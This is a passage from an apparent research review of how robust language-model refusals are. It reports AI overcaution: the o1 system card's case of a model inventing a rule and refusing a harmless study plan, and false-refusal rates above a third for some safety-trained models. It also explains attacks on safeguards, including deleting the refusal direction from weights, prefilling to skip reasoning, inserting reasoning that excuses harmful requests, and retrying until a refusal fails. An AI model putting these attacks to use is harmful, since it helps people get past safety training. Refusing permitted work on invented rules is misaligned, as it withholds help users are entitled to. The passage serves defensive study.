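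The method also has drawbacks. Llama-3's score on a test of conversation quality fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10, although extra refusals alone had already lowered it to 6.3. DeepRefusal falsely refused 28.5% of harmless test prompts, compared with 20% for the same training without deletion. When Xie and colleagues deleted the direction everywhere, the rate rose to 49.5%. In that set of tests, removal succeeded 3.3% of the time at the preferred setting rather than 0.2%, so the figure for Llama-3 isn't very stable.

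### Hiding the direction from the attacker

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues developed, makes the direction hard to measure in the first place. An attacker finds it by comparing average activations for harmful and harmless requests. INSEP trains the model until the two groups overlap along that line. If $p$ is a request's position along the direction, the training reduces

$$d = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \text{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})},$$

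which is large when the two averages are far apart compared with the spread within each group. At every step, an automated adversary picks the requests that are still easiest to tell apart, and the training works on those.

A model could satisfy this condition by no longer distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so INSEP also trains it to keep giving the refusals and ordinary answers it gave before. Those refusals are the model's own, saved in advance, so the method doesn't add explanations or lengthen existing ones.

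In Llama-3.2-1B, the gap between the averages for harmful and harmless requests at one layer shrank from 5.4 standard deviations to about 0.1. Accuracy at picking the harmful request from a pair of one harmful and one harmless request, using their positions along the direction, fell from 99.7% to chance. A different direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but deleting it produced an average harm score of only 0.04. Refusal no longer depended on any direction that these two methods could find.

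Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using prefilling and four attacks that edit the model's parameters. Averaged over all attacks and models, the harm score was 0.50 without a defence and 0.08 with INSEP. On Qwen2.5-7B, the basic removal attack scored 0.80 on the undefended model and 0.05 on the defended one. Retraining without the term for $d$ raised the defended model's score to 0.38. Roughly half of the protection therefore seems to come from training on the refusals again, and the rest from making the two groups overlap.

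They also checked whether the defended models still worked. One rival defence had a harm score of 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B but refused 86% of harmless prompts, and another produced many incoherent answers on Mistral-7B. INSEP's worst result was on Phi-4, which refused about 22% of harmless prompts.

The newer open models in this set weren't reliably harder to attack. Qwen3-14B, one of the newest, was released in 2025, and its results without a defence imply a harm score of about 0.93 under the strongest attack, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for OLMo-2-13B, from 2024. Both models had ordinary safety training, so any improvements in that training since 2024 don't seem to have fixed this vulnerability.

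INSEP has limits. Most of the attacks measured the direction on requests that overlap with INSEP's training data. INSEP also worked in one test with separate requests, where the defended model had a harm score of 0.03, compared with 0.49 for the undefended model. An attacker who could measure the direction at several points in the prompt reached 0.33 on Llama-3.2-1B, although a more demanding version of the training lowered that to 0.13. Nobody has tested an attacker who searches for the best direction in the defended model itself. An attacker can also bypass the defense by training the model on harmful examples. After 100 steps of this training, the defended Llama model had a harm score of 0.72 and the undefended one 0.73.

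Brugere and colleagues didn't include extended refusals among the rival defences. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only one kind of removal and no rival defences. It's therefore unknown whether extended refusals would withstand the stronger attacks, or whether combining them with INSEP would help.

### More than one direction

All of this assumes that one direction largely controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that this is only partly true. They measured separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Some were safety refusals, such as refusing to write hate speech or help with a crime. Others had nothing to do with safety, such as refusing a request that was incomplete or that assumed the model had a body.

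The directions were clearly different. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When the researchers removed a direction based on safety refusals, Gemma stopped refusing requests for hate speech and help with crimes. But in the four categories unrelated to safety, 34 to 45% of its refusals remained, so those refusals must partly depend on something else.

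The effect of removing a refusal direction also depends heavily on which requests the attacker uses to measure it. In another test on Gemma, removing the direction measured on any single category of request reversed at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set. The best direction from a mixture of categories reversed 81%, but one way of mixing them averaged only 46% over five random draws. A defence may therefore look strong only because the attacker measured the direction on an unhelpful set of requests, which is a reason for caution about every result in this area, including the good ones for extended refusals.

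Adding any of the 11 directions with enough strength made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues explain this with a tool that breaks activations into many small features, only a few of which are active at once. The different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and each kind also had its own features that affected the refusal's style or subject.

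The directions differed mostly in the reason the model gave for refusing. Gemma normally refused a question about human taxidermy on legal and ethical grounds. After the researchers added a direction based on requests beyond the model's abilities, it still refused, but the reason it gave was that an AI can't perform taxidermy. Across 50 harmful requests, refusals that cited the model's abilities or identity rose from 6 to 26, and the model still refused almost every request. The reverse change, towards safety reasons, was smaller, and two of the six changes the researchers tried had no effect.

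In these models, then, the stated reason can change while the decision to refuse stays the same. Training on richer reasons might therefore enrich only the features for style and subject, leaving the shared core as easy to delete as before. But Joad and colleagues studied models with ordinary safety training, and extended refusals could link the reason and the decision more closely. Abu Shairah and colleagues' results may be a sign of this, since deleting the direction damaged their models but left every answer from the original models coherent. The damage could also come from the neutral overviews, which mix refusing with ordinary explanation in a single answer.

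## Does reasoning about safety rules before answering make refusals more robust?

Models that reason about written safety rules before answering seem to resist jailbreaks better, although in most published comparisons the models also differed in other ways. They are much less reliable when they have to work out for themselves that a request is harmful. Users don't see this reasoning, so developers can infer little from these results about whether the refusal a user reads should include a reason.

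### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for its o-series, a line of models that write long private reasoning before they answer. Developers had used written safety rules before, but mainly to decide which answers to reward. The model never saw the rules and had to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly:

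1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model a large set of requests, each with the safety rules for that type of request. The model writes private reasoning that refers to the rules, then an answer. A second model, which can also see the rules, scores the results so that OpenAI can filter out the bad ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the examples and trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
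4. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on more requests, and a judge model with access to the rules rewards it for following them.

Nobody has to write the reasoning or the answers by hand. If $x$ is a request, $c$ the reasoning and $r$ the answer, the third step minimises

$$-\log P(c \mid x) \;-\; \log P(r \mid x, c).$$

The model generated $c$ with the rules in its context, but the rules don't appear in either term. To make the reasoning more probable, the model has to learn to recall the rules from the request alone. The second term trains it to answer after reasoning, whereas in a typical explained refusal the model declines first and then gives its reason.

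In the fourth step, the judge scores the model's responses against the rules, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. OpenAI also ran ablation studies, which change or remove parts of the training to see what each contributes. According to the paper's introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reproduces with a Chinese translation, the training on reasoning gave the model a strong starting point, and reinforcement learning then refined its reasoning. The introduction doesn't give the size of either effect.

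### What the user sees

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing the owner. The user encodes the request and tells the model not to print the decoded version. In its private reasoning, o1 decodes the message, notices that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the rule against helping people break the law and concludes that it must refuse. Its visible answer is "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

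OpenAI describes this answer as following its "hard refusal style guidelines". The reasons appear only in the private reasoning, and the visible refusal is as terse as an older model's. Deliberative alignment is therefore evidence for training a model to reason about why a request is harmful, but not for explaining the refusal to the user. To test whether explanations make refusals more robust, a developer would have to compare models with the same private reasoning and different refusal messages.

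A user who sees only a terse refusal can't spot and correct a mistake in the reasoning behind it. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the example of a user who wanted help with a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model's reasoning moved from admissions essays to cheating, and the model invented a rule against writing the plan. The user saw only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Such mistakes are rare. An automated monitor flagged 91 cases of invented rules in about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, an earlier version.

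Written rules can cause problems even when the model remembers them correctly. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that safety principles expressed only as code-like rules can make a model too strict or brittle, and so less helpful.

### How much safer was o1?

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. The table gives scores out of 100, and higher is better throughout.

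| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, counting only the most effective jailbreaks | 22 | 72 |
| Jailbreaks written by human testers | 86 | 94 |
| Jailbreaks found in real ChatGPT use | 97 | 99 |
| Difficult requests for disallowed content | 71 | 92 |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 92 | 94 |

The StrongREJECT score is deliberately strict. If $g_{ij}$ is the safety of the model's answer to request $i$ under jailbreak technique $j$, and $T_i$ is the tenth of the techniques that work best on that request, the score is

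$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{j \in T_i} g_{ij}.$$

With 30 techniques, only the three most damaging for each request would count, so a model can score badly on this test even if it resists most jailbreaks.

The rise from 22 to 72 is large, and o1 didn't achieve it by refusing more harmless questions. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than deliberative alignment, including the large amount of reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. The smaller o1-mini scored 83, so models that reasoned better weren't always safer.

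The attacks also favoured o1 because people had essentially designed them against models without deliberative alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed this out in *On Deliberative Alignment* and predicted that new jailbreaks would target the reasoning. Later attacks have done so. For example, Struppek and colleagues used prefilled answers to skip GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. OpenAI has long since replaced o1, so its scores mainly show what the method first achieved.

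### Teaching smaller models to reason about safety

Other developers often copy the method by training a small model on reasoning that a larger one wrote. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with all 42 pairings of seven teacher models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) and six student models (0.5 to 14 billion). Each teacher read a request together with the relevant safety policies, then wrote its reasoning and an answer. The researchers removed the policies, filtered the answers with a safety classifier and trained the students on the remaining examples. They then trained the students further with reinforcement learning.

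The paper's most relevant test uses an adaptive attacker, another language model that rewrites the request over up to eight rounds. The attacker succeeded 88% of the time against the ordinary chat version of Llama-3.2-1B and 68% after deliberative alignment. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 68% to 18%.

The improvement for Qwen is very large, but the ordinary versions hadn't received the extra safety training, so the reasoning may not account for all of it. A fair control would train the student models on the same requests and answers with the reasoning deleted. Cao and colleagues' test of Answer-Then-Check comes closest to that control, and it suggested that the reasoning itself contributed.

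Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves, but their students weren't consistently safer. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student learned from a very small teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by 48 to 57%.

#### What the student keeps from its original training

Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers from the student models for each harmful request. For a significant share of the requests where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. They see this as room for improvement, but it also means an attacker could get an unsafe answer by retrying. A student that answers safely 60% of the time has about a 98% chance of giving at least one unsafe answer in eight independent tries.

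Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe answers to the model that each student had been before the safety training, which they call the base model. They ran both versions on the same request and answer, then compared their activations at the last token:

$$\text{sim}(r) = \frac{h_{\text{student}} \cdot h_{\text{base}}}{\lVert h_{\text{student}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{base}} \rVert}.$$

The similarity was higher for unsafe answers than for safe ones, and even the unsafe answers tended to include reasoning. The researchers think the student has learned to reason like its teacher but still sometimes falls back on its old behaviour.

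Their remedy is to generate eight answers and return the one least similar to the base model. The table shows the average change as a percentage of the rate or score with a single answer. For example, a 28% reduction would lower an attack success rate of 50% to 36%. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Stage of training | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | GSM8K score | MMLU score |
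|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from the teacher | −28% | −31% | −35% | −8% | −11% |
| After reinforcement learning too | −22% | −35% | −48% | −5% | −10% |

The drops of 5 to 11% in other abilities seem too large to call minimal, as Pathmanathan and Huang do. The method also takes at least eight times as much computation per answer. Still, it did far better than choosing the answer in which the student was most confident. Choosing by confidence increased attack success by 46 to 87% after the first stage, apparently because the students were often more confident when they were wrong.

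The similarity result may have a simpler explanation. Safety training changes refusals more than anything else, so almost any refusal should look less like the base model's output than almost any helpful answer. Choosing the least similar answer may therefore simply select refusals. If so, it would also select refusals of harmless requests, which tests of mathematics and general knowledge wouldn't reveal.

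The remedy added almost nothing against the adaptive attacker. Attack success fell from 68% to 66% on Llama and stayed at 18% on Qwen. The results also call for caution because the same classifier, Llama Guard, filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the attacks. The student models may partly have learned to produce answers that Llama Guard labels safe.

### When the model has to infer the harm

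Reasoning about a rule helps only if the model realises that the rule applies. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, stated either openly or only by implication. To imply a request, they split it into incomplete pieces, scattered them through a long text and asked a neutral question about the whole. The table gives the average percentage of safe responses.

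| Length of surrounding text | Harm stated openly | Harm only implied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 55 |
| 16,000 tokens | 96 | 43 |
| 64,000 tokens | 95 | 42 |

A response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five harm scores, so some of the "safe" responses may have been partly harmful or simply confused.

When the text was 64,000 tokens long and the harm was implied, GPT-5.2 responded safely in 75 to 82% of cases, depending on how the pieces fitted together, and Gemini 3 Pro in 11 to 17%. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

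Failing to put the pieces together doesn't seem to be the models' main problem. Fu and colleagues split up harmless requests in the same way, and GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed 100% of the hardest type in the longest texts. With harmful requests of that type, it responded safely only 40% of the time.

GPT-OSS-120B, which has adjustable reasoning effort, gave more safe responses when it reasoned more. With 64,000 tokens of surrounding text, its safe responses rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no surrounding text, they rose from 72% to 91% and 92%. This is better evidence that private reasoning helps than the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, because the model and the attack stayed the same.

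Fu and colleagues also sorted the failures of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B by what went wrong in its reasoning. At low reasoning effort, it failed to recognise the harm in 73% of all cases, and at high effort in 13%. The share of cases in which it noticed a danger but complied anyway fell from 20% to 10%. Most of the benefit of higher effort therefore seems to come from noticing the harm, though an analysis of written reasoning can't prove what caused the final decision.

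#### Safety training for reasoning models

Extra safety training gave more mixed results. Fu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and two versions of it with different safety training. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Safe, harm stated | Safe, harm implied | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 34 | 1.6 |
| SafePATH | 100 | 82 | 41.2 |
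| STAR-1 | 100 | 55 | 36.4 |

Both safety-trained versions scored perfectly on openly harmful requests, but when the harm was implied, 18% of SafePATH's responses and 45% of STAR-1's were unsafe. STAR-1's training examples contain reasoning from written safety policies, much like OpenAI's, so training a model to reason about rules doesn't guarantee that it will detect when they apply.

Both versions also refused more than a third of the harmless questions, so a model can reason privately about safety and still make the false refusals that Kim and Kim found in models trained on terse statements. These extra refusals aren't inevitable, since o1 refused only about 6% of XSTest.

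### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI later changed what its models reason about. o1 and o3 had decided whether to comply or refuse mostly based on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. The OpenAI team, a different one from the team that trained models to write "sorry" at every position, sent o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. One was worded neutrally and the other more suspiciously. o3 answered the neutral request in full and refused the other in a single sentence.

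Safe completion, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to consider how much harm its answer could do. The first stage of training still follows deliberative alignment, but the examples now include full answers, general guidance without usable detail, and refusals with a brief reason and some alternatives.

In reinforcement learning, one model scores the answer's helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety $s$ from 0 to 1. The reward is

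$$R = h \cdot s.$$

Some invented scores for a risky question show how this works:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scoring models receive only the request and the final answer, so a reason that stays in the private reasoning doesn't increase the reward by itself. Stating the reason in the answer can increase it, because Yuan and colleagues count "transparent, well-reasoned refusals" as a form of help. This gives the model a direct incentive to explain its refusals, but the purpose is to make them more useful, not harder to get around.

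#### What safe completion changed

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completion made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. When the intent was clearly malicious, the two models were similarly safe overall, but the safe-completion model scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of that difference comes from how the scale is defined, since a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a refusal that teaches the user something about safety gets the next one up.

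People who compared the two models on 2,000 prompts rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers and 87% of the other model's answers as safe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer more helpful 30% of the time. The rest were ties.

The gains were larger between OpenAI's released models. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points when intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Its failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 15% of its unsafe answers were moderately or seriously harmful, compared with 43% of o3's. However, GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the controlled comparison is better evidence of the method's effect.

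In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe only on clearly malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. Some loss isn't surprising, because a model that tries to give part of an answer has more chances to give too much.

These experiments don't measure resistance to a determined attacker, because the prompts came from ordinary use and the tests didn't include prefilling or a standard jailbreak benchmark. Safe completion also changes which requests the model answers, how much detail it gives and how it refuses, so even a good jailbreak result wouldn't show that the visible reasons caused it.

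### How OpenAI wanted refusals to sound

OpenAI's preferred wording for refusals changed between these two methods. In December 2024, its example of a good refusal was one bare sentence, but by August 2025 it was training models to decline courteously, with "a brief rationale and constructive alternatives".

In one of the training examples, a user asks how to leave a shop with earbuds after paying only for gum. In its private reasoning, the assistant identifies this as a request for help with theft and plans a refusal that mentions the consequences. In its visible answer, it declines, explains that hiding goods and leaving without paying is illegal in most places, and suggests saving up for the earbuds. It gives the user a reason without quoting the policy or saying which words in the request led to the refusal.

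If a user openly states an intention to cause harm, the model should disengage with a polite refusal, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information. This guidance dates from the launch of GPT-5, and OpenAI may have revised it for later models.

OpenAI's controlled setup could also test whether the wording of refusals alone affects robustness. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same private reasoning and the same decisions about what to refuse, but have only one explain its refusals. They could then attack both with jailbreaks, including some that are revised in response to each refusal.

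## Does the reasoning decide the refusal, or does it follow a decision already made?

Researchers can often predict whether a small reasoning model will refuse a request before it writes any reasoning. But for requests the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with, the outcome can depend on which reasoning it happens to write. Longer reasoning won't necessarily make a model harder to attack if the outcome is already decided when the reasoning starts. If the outcome depends on the reasoning, the reasoning can help the model refuse a disguised harmful request, but attackers can also try to manipulate it.

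### Predicting the outcome from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests, mostly jailbreaks, and several thousand harmless requests that look risky. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. The researchers then trained a probe to predict that vote from the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning.

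They report the probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s$ is the refusal score that the probe assigns,

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(\text{a refused request}) > s(\text{an answered request})\big),$$

with the two requests picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe reached 0.84 to 0.95, and its accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliances, was 76 to 88%. A second probe that had only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance, so the information was in the activations and not in the word. It was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end.

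This is good evidence that the outcome is predictable, but weaker evidence that the model has already decided. The control probe used the first word of the reasoning, not the wording of the request. A probe that only measured how blatantly harmful a request is might also predict refusals quite well. The reasoning could still affect the outcome, even if the outcome can often be predicted beforehand.

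Some causal evidence for early decisions comes from research on tool calling, not refusal. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before its first reasoning token. Pushing the model's activations along the direction for that decision reversed the behaviour in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model's reasoning then often justified the new choice instead of resisting it.

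### How soon the outcome stops changing

Ri and colleagues also measured how much was still open partway through. They sampled eight reasoning traces (complete pieces of reasoning) for each request, cut each trace at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length, and drew eight final answers from every cut. If a share $q$ of those answers are refusals, the continuation variance is

$$4q(1-q).$$

For a refusal rate $p$, the measure $4p(1-p)$ is 1 when refusals and compliances are equally common and 0 when every answer has the same outcome. A refusal rate of 0.95 gives $4 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.19$. The average was below 0.2 at the 20% cut in all four models, and it fell further at later cuts. With eight answers per shortened trace, the smallest nonzero value is 0.44, which occurs when one answer differs from the other seven. More than half of the shortened traces must therefore have produced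 eight identical outcomes.

However, the measure can miss cases where later reasoning reverses the outcome. If the first fifth of a trace always leads to a refusal and the whole trace always leads to compliance, the variance is zero at both points.

Comparing answers given with and without reasoning closes much of this gap. Ri and colleagues drew 32 answers to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off, then compared the majority outcomes. Depending on the model and the set of requests, 70 to 97% of outcomes stayed the same. Where they changed, thinking shifted how readily each model refused, which reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 complied more often with thinking on, so more attacks succeeded but false refusals fell. GPT-OSS-20B refused more often, so fewer attacks succeeded but false refusals rose. Forcing the models to think past their natural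 stopping point made little further difference.

#### Sentences that look like deliberation

A model's reasoning can look like a debate, with a worry about harm in one sentence and a plan to help in the next. Ri and colleagues took four reasoning traces for each of 500 requests and had three large models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. In a check, all three models agreed on 64% of sentences, so the labels are usable but noisy.

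Only 15 to 34% of traces contained any swing between the two sides. For each swing, the researchers drew 100 final answers from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. About 74% of swings came when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome. Between 71 and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect, and 87 to 98% of the swings that did have one moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. Real deliberation therefore seems to happen in these models, but not often.

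*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models. Their reasoning mostly stayed safe, and when it became harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful too. The models rarely explored a harmful possibility and then returned to a safe answer.

### A refusal signal that drops just before the answer

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite, a refusal signal that lasts through the reasoning and then disappears. They trained a probe on final-token activations from 256 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half ordinary chat, and then applied it to every token of the reasoning.

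In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose and levelled off at a high value, sometimes as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off about 3% of these heads brought attack success below 10%. Retraining also reduced compliance in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they had learned to imitate its reasoning. Before retraining, they complied with 32% and 31% of the requests in JailbreakBench. After training on the 700 examples with the largest drops, they complied with 5% and 3%, compared with 2.5% and 1% after training on all 40,000 examples. So the retraining mostly had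 to teach these models to refuse requests they could already identify as harmful.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) supports that interpretation. Among harmful responses that included extended thinking, 67% mentioned safety or ethics in the reasoning.

But the probe learned to separate refusals of harmful requests from answers to harmless ones, so its high score during the reasoning may reflect the harmfulness of the request rather than an intention to refuse. Kwon found that prefilled models comply with requests their activations clearly mark as harmful. The model here might also represent the request as harmful throughout its reasoning, despite having been likely to comply from the start.

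#### Or at the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the same two distilled models in *First Token Matters* and located the collapse at the start of the reasoning rather than the end. They measured the refusal signal along directions taken from ordinary chat models of the same family. The signal in the reasoning models roughly matched that in the chat models while they processed a harmful request, then fell far below it at the first generated token.

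The two studies probably disagree mostly because they measure different things. When a chat model refuses, it starts with "I can't", while a distilled reasoning model nearly always starts with "Okay" or "Alright", even if it later refuses. Some drop along a chat model's refusal direction is therefore expected, whether or not the reasoning model goes on to refuse.

How the reasoning starts does matter, however. When the researchers forced it to begin with a single safety-related token, attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 37% to 4% in the Llama version and from 49% to 20% in the Qwen version. Longer openings weren't reliably better. With a full sentence about thinking of safety first, false refusals on XSTest rose from 5% to 22% in the Llama version and from 13% to 38% in the Qwen version, so part of the gain came from refusing more requests in general.

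### What happens when researchers change the reasoning

Probes can only show what is predictable. To find out whether the reasoning affects the outcome, researchers have to change the reasoning while keeping the request the same.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this by sampling. They gave four models 2,446 harmful and borderline requests, generated five reasoning traces for each request and drew five answers from each trace. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the request alone determined the outcome, scores should vary almost as much among answers from the same trace as among all answers to the same request. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

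| Model | Same request | Same request and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this reduction is a statistical artefact, because the first column uses up to 25 answers per request and the second uses groups of five. Suppose one answer in 25 is a 1 and the rest are 0. The standard deviation is 0.20 over all 25 answers, but the average of the five groups' standard deviations is only 0.08, even if the reasoning had no effect on the answers. This fall of about 60% is larger than those in the first three models. GPT-OSS-20B's fall of 93% is too large to explain this way.

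Individual requests give clearer evidence for the distilled models. For one request, the researchers sampled ten answers from each of the distilled Llama model's five reasoning traces. Three traces led to a refusal in all ten answers, and the other two led to full compliance in all ten. The request was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the reasoning.

#### Where in the reasoning

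Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 requests of this kind for each of two models and regenerated the rest of the reasoning after each sentence. The outcome often became fixed after the first sentence in the distilled Llama model, but settled gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

The first sentences that affected whether the model refused were surprisingly similar. In one example, an opening that presented the request as someone else's question led to a refusal in all 15 continuations, while one that presented it as a problem for the model to work out led to an average compliance score of 0.98. The same sentences had much the same effect on the distilled Qwen model, perhaps because both models had learned from the same teacher. When such a small difference in framing changes the outcome, it is hard to describe the model as weighing up reasons.

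#### Reasoning that supports a refusal

*Beyond a Single Direction* gives the most direct measure of how strongly reasoning can sustain a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama model had refused and pushed the model's activations away from refusal, varying how they treated its reasoning.

| Activations pushed towards compliance? | Reasoning | Complied |
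|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten during the push | 94% |
| No | Text from the rewritten version | 48% |

Keeping the original reasoning prevented many of the reversals that occurred without it. In the last row, altering the reasoning alone reversed nearly half of the refusals. The table lacks a condition with no reasoning and no push, so some of the 70% might come from removing the reasoning alone. That would still mean the reasoning had supported the refusal.

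Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short made the same model refuse more, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because the requests did. *Beyond a Single Direction* used only requests that the model refused, so the original reasoning led to refusals, while Yin and colleagues included many that it answered. Reasoning seems to reinforce whichever outcome it is leading to. This also fits Ri and colleagues' finding that thinking made some models refuse more and others less.

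Inserted reasoning can change GPT-OSS-20B's decisions in both directions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) inserted reasoning that treated seven harmless requests as harmful, and the model refused all of them. When the inserted reasoning excused harmful requests, the model complied with six out of ten, and with five in a repeat. These samples are tiny, and the model didn't write the reasoning. But the result agrees with Struppek and colleagues' much larger test of GPT-OSS-120B, in which an imitated safety assessment usually got the model to comply. Writing a model's reasoning for it helps an attacker more when that reasoning has more control over the decision.

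### Does reasoning make the refusal direction harder to remove?

Someone with a copy of the model's parameters can delete the refusal direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried this on all four models, measuring the direction either at the end of the request or across the reasoning. Deleting the direction measured across the reasoning cut the refusal rate on 487 separate requests from 93% to 3.5% in GPT-OSS-20B, from 60% to 7.5% in Qwen3-8B, and from 39% to 0.4% and 30% to 4% in the two distilled models.

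The attack was less reliable on the hardest cases, which weakens the evidence that reasoning offers almost no protection. On 24 requests that all four models normally refused, the average compliance score (out of 1) after removing the direction was 0.52 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.50 for Qwen3-8B. When the direction was measured at the end of the request, 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning traces never finished, and some became gibberish or repetitive.

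Removal also damaged the models more than it usually damages chat models, whose other abilities barely changed in Arditi and colleagues' tests. Scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning questions typically fell by 5 to 30% of their original value, for example from 60% to between 42 and 57%. An attacker can still remove most refusals, but gets a less capable model. The directions from the request and from the reasoning were not very similar, which suggests that refusal in these models depends on more than one direction.

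### Why these results can all be true

The outcomes of many requests vary for three reasons: the requests differ, the model writes different reasoning for the same request, and it can give different answers after the same reasoning. If $z$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $x$ is the request and $c$ the reasoning, the total variance is

$$\text{Var}(z) = \text{Var}_x\big(E[z \mid x]\big) + E_x\big[\text{Var}_c\big(E[z \mid x, c]\big)\big] + E_{x,c}\big[\text{Var}(z \mid x, c)\big].$$

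Ri and colleagues' probe mostly concerns the first term, the differences between requests. Their continuation variance, which they measured after the full reasoning, concerns the last term. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the middle term, the effect of different reasoning on the same request.

Suppose a model always refuses 45 of 100 requests, always answers another 45, and may refuse or answer the remaining ten, depending on its reasoning. Someone who knew each request's refusal rate could predict 95% of outcomes before the reasoning began, and once the reasoning was complete, the outcome would never vary. Both results resemble Ri and colleagues' findings, yet the reasoning would still decide whether the model refused each of the ten uncertain requests.

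Those ten matter most to an attacker who can try again. If each new trace has a 50% chance of leading to compliance, at least one of five independent tries will succeed 97% of the time. Giving the model more time to think wouldn't help unless it made the reasoning end in a refusal more often.

The results on timing are also compatible, because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests whose outcome depended on the reasoning, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all of theirs. A model can decide most requests immediately and still take longer on a few difficult ones. Ri and colleagues note that in other reasoning tasks, too, early activations predict the final answer much less well for hard questions.

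### What defenders of deliberative training can reply

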